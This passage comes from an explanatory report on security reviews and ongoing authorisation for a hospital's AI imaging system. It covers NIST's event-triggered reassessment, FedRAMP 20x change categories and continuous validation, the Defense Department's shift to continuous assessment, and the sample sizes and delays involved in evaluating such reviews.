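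If the reviewers confirm the repairs, a conditional authorisation runs from 18 January to 16 April 2027 and covers silent running and the small group. Normal use requires a second decision and could begin on 1 March at the earliest. Without that decision, the links close on 16 April.

### When the system changes after the review

The main objection to such a review is that it describes the system on only one day. The group trains a new model every week, so it will produce at least twelve during the conditional authorisation. At the rate VulnCheck counted in 2026, nearly 28,000 new CVEs will also appear in that time. Few of them will concern the hospital, but the January scan can't identify which.

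NIST's answer is ongoing authorisation. After one complete review, staff monitor the system and report to the official, who reconsiders the risk at fixed intervals and whenever certain events occur. They repeat only the checks that a change affects. NIST wrote its list of possible events in 2018, and it includes new applications, new kinds of data, new information about vulnerabilities and changes among suppliers. For the hospital, the list could look like this:

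| Event | What the reviewers repeat | What may run meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly training on the same kind of data | Automatic checks of the file's format and hash, and a test on a fixed set of scans | The previous model |
| New model from outside | All checks on the model file, including loading it in isolation | The previous model |
| New data source | Its origin, the threat model and the connection agreement | The system without that source |
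| New tool, such as a language model that drafts reports | The threat model, followed by a new decision | The system without the tool |
| New critical flaw | Who can reach it, and whether anyone has used it | The system, if staff can block access to the flaw that day |

Only a critical flaw is likely to interrupt the service. The other events delay an improvement while the approved version keeps running, so doctors have less reason to press for a hasty review.

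The scheme fails if nobody notices the event. The student started a second notebook server without telling anyone, and another researcher may add a data source just as quietly. The outbound limits help because a new outside source or service won't work until someone asks for an exception. The serving machine can also refuse any model whose hash is not on the approved list.

Ongoing authorisation also needs more infrastructure than a small research group usually has. NIST considers switching to it impractical if much of the monitoring is still manual. Until the hospital has automated most of its monitoring, an end date on the authorisation is useful because someone will have to review the system again even if every alarm has failed.

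### How US agencies handle change

FedRAMP is moving in this direction with 20x, a newer route to approval that relies on automated evidence. *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, a set of FedRAMP rules from the 20x pilot phase, requires providers to treat a failed automatic check as a vulnerability. They must do the same if the checking process breaks down, which keeps a lack of alerts from being mistaken for a healthy system. An independent assessor, or in some cases FedRAMP itself, must examine how the checks work. FedRAMP (2026) also requires providers to have verified their evidence within the seven days before they apply.

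Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), from a law firm, explains how the new rules sort important changes:

| Kind of change | What the provider must do |
| --- | --- |
| Routine and recurring | Nothing in advance, and no notice |
| Adaptive: occasional, with no substantial new risk | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative: likely to alter earlier judgements of risk | Notify agencies 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after checking the result |

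Providers also report every quarter on their changes, incidents and accepted vulnerabilities. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that they generally no longer need the government's permission to improve their services. This saves time, but the provider now decides which category a change belongs to and has an interest in choosing the less demanding one. FedRAMP's approval doesn't replace an agency's own authorisation to operate, so an agency can still decide not to use a service.

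A hospital that borrows these categories should be careful with the routine one. Altered labels would reach the model through weekly training, which seems to fit that category. Routine changes can go ahead without a meeting, but they still need the automatic checks.

It is too early to know how well 20x works. The rules took effect for new 20x certifications on 4 July 2026, and FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full certification in Class C, formerly the moderate level, on 2 November. In mid-October it was still publishing proposed pilot requirements for Class D, the highest. The older route stops accepting new applicants on 11 June 2027. FedRAMP says that route's monthly scans are already insufficient under CISA's new directive. FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that has not adopted the new vulnerability rules by 7 March 2027.

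In September 2025, the US Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, announced that it would replace periodic "snapshot in time" assessments with automated, continuous ones. It criticised its earlier process for relying on static checklists and manual work. The new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct has five phases, which ExecutiveGov lists as design, build, test, onboard and operations. A review before connection would mostly fall within testing and onboarding. The department shares the objection to one-off reviews, but its announcement contains no results to show that its solution works.

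### Do reviews prevent break-ins, and what do they cost?

The attacks of 2026 offer only indirect evidence that reviews help. Basic checks would have caught the missing login on MONAI Label and the default keys on LiteLLM gateways, but these failures don't show how often attackers break into reviewed systems, or how many unreviewed systems come to no harm. A simple comparison of the two groups could also mislead, because institutions that review their systems probably take more care in other ways.

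A controlled trial of whether reviews prevent break-ins would need thousands of systems. If 2% of unreviewed systems suffer a break-in each year and a review halves that figure, the trial would need about 2,300 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Missing logins are easier to study because they are more common. If reviews reduced the share of systems without a login from 20% to 10%, about 200 systems in each group would be enough. A large university could come close to such a trial by reviewing departments in random order and scanning all of them from inside its network, though this would measure missing logins rather than break-ins.

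Figures on delay come mainly from cloud services that sell to the US government. FedRAMP (2025) reported in June 2025 that authorisation took 30 days or less from submission. Ignyte, a company that sells compliance services, estimates that FedRAMP 20x shortens the process from more than 18 months to about three. The two figures are probably measured from different starting points, since a provider can spend months preparing its submission. Neither is a good guide to how long a hospital project with six parts would take.

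In the hospital's case, normal use begins at least eleven weeks after the director's first decision: five for repairs and the rehearsal, and six for the trial stages. Until then, doctors read scans as before, without whatever benefit the outlines would have brought. The staff time is easier to estimate than that lost benefit, and the group would have to spend much of it anyway, because the labelling server needs repair whether or not it is connected.

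Institutions can avoid some of the work by sharing reviews. NIST allows a federal agency to accept another organisation's evidence about a shared system if the agency's own official accepts the risk. The official has to consider how old the evidence is, whether the operating environments differ and how sensitive the new data is. Two hospitals that run the same labelling software could similarly share their checks of its code and default settings, but each would still have to test its own firewall.
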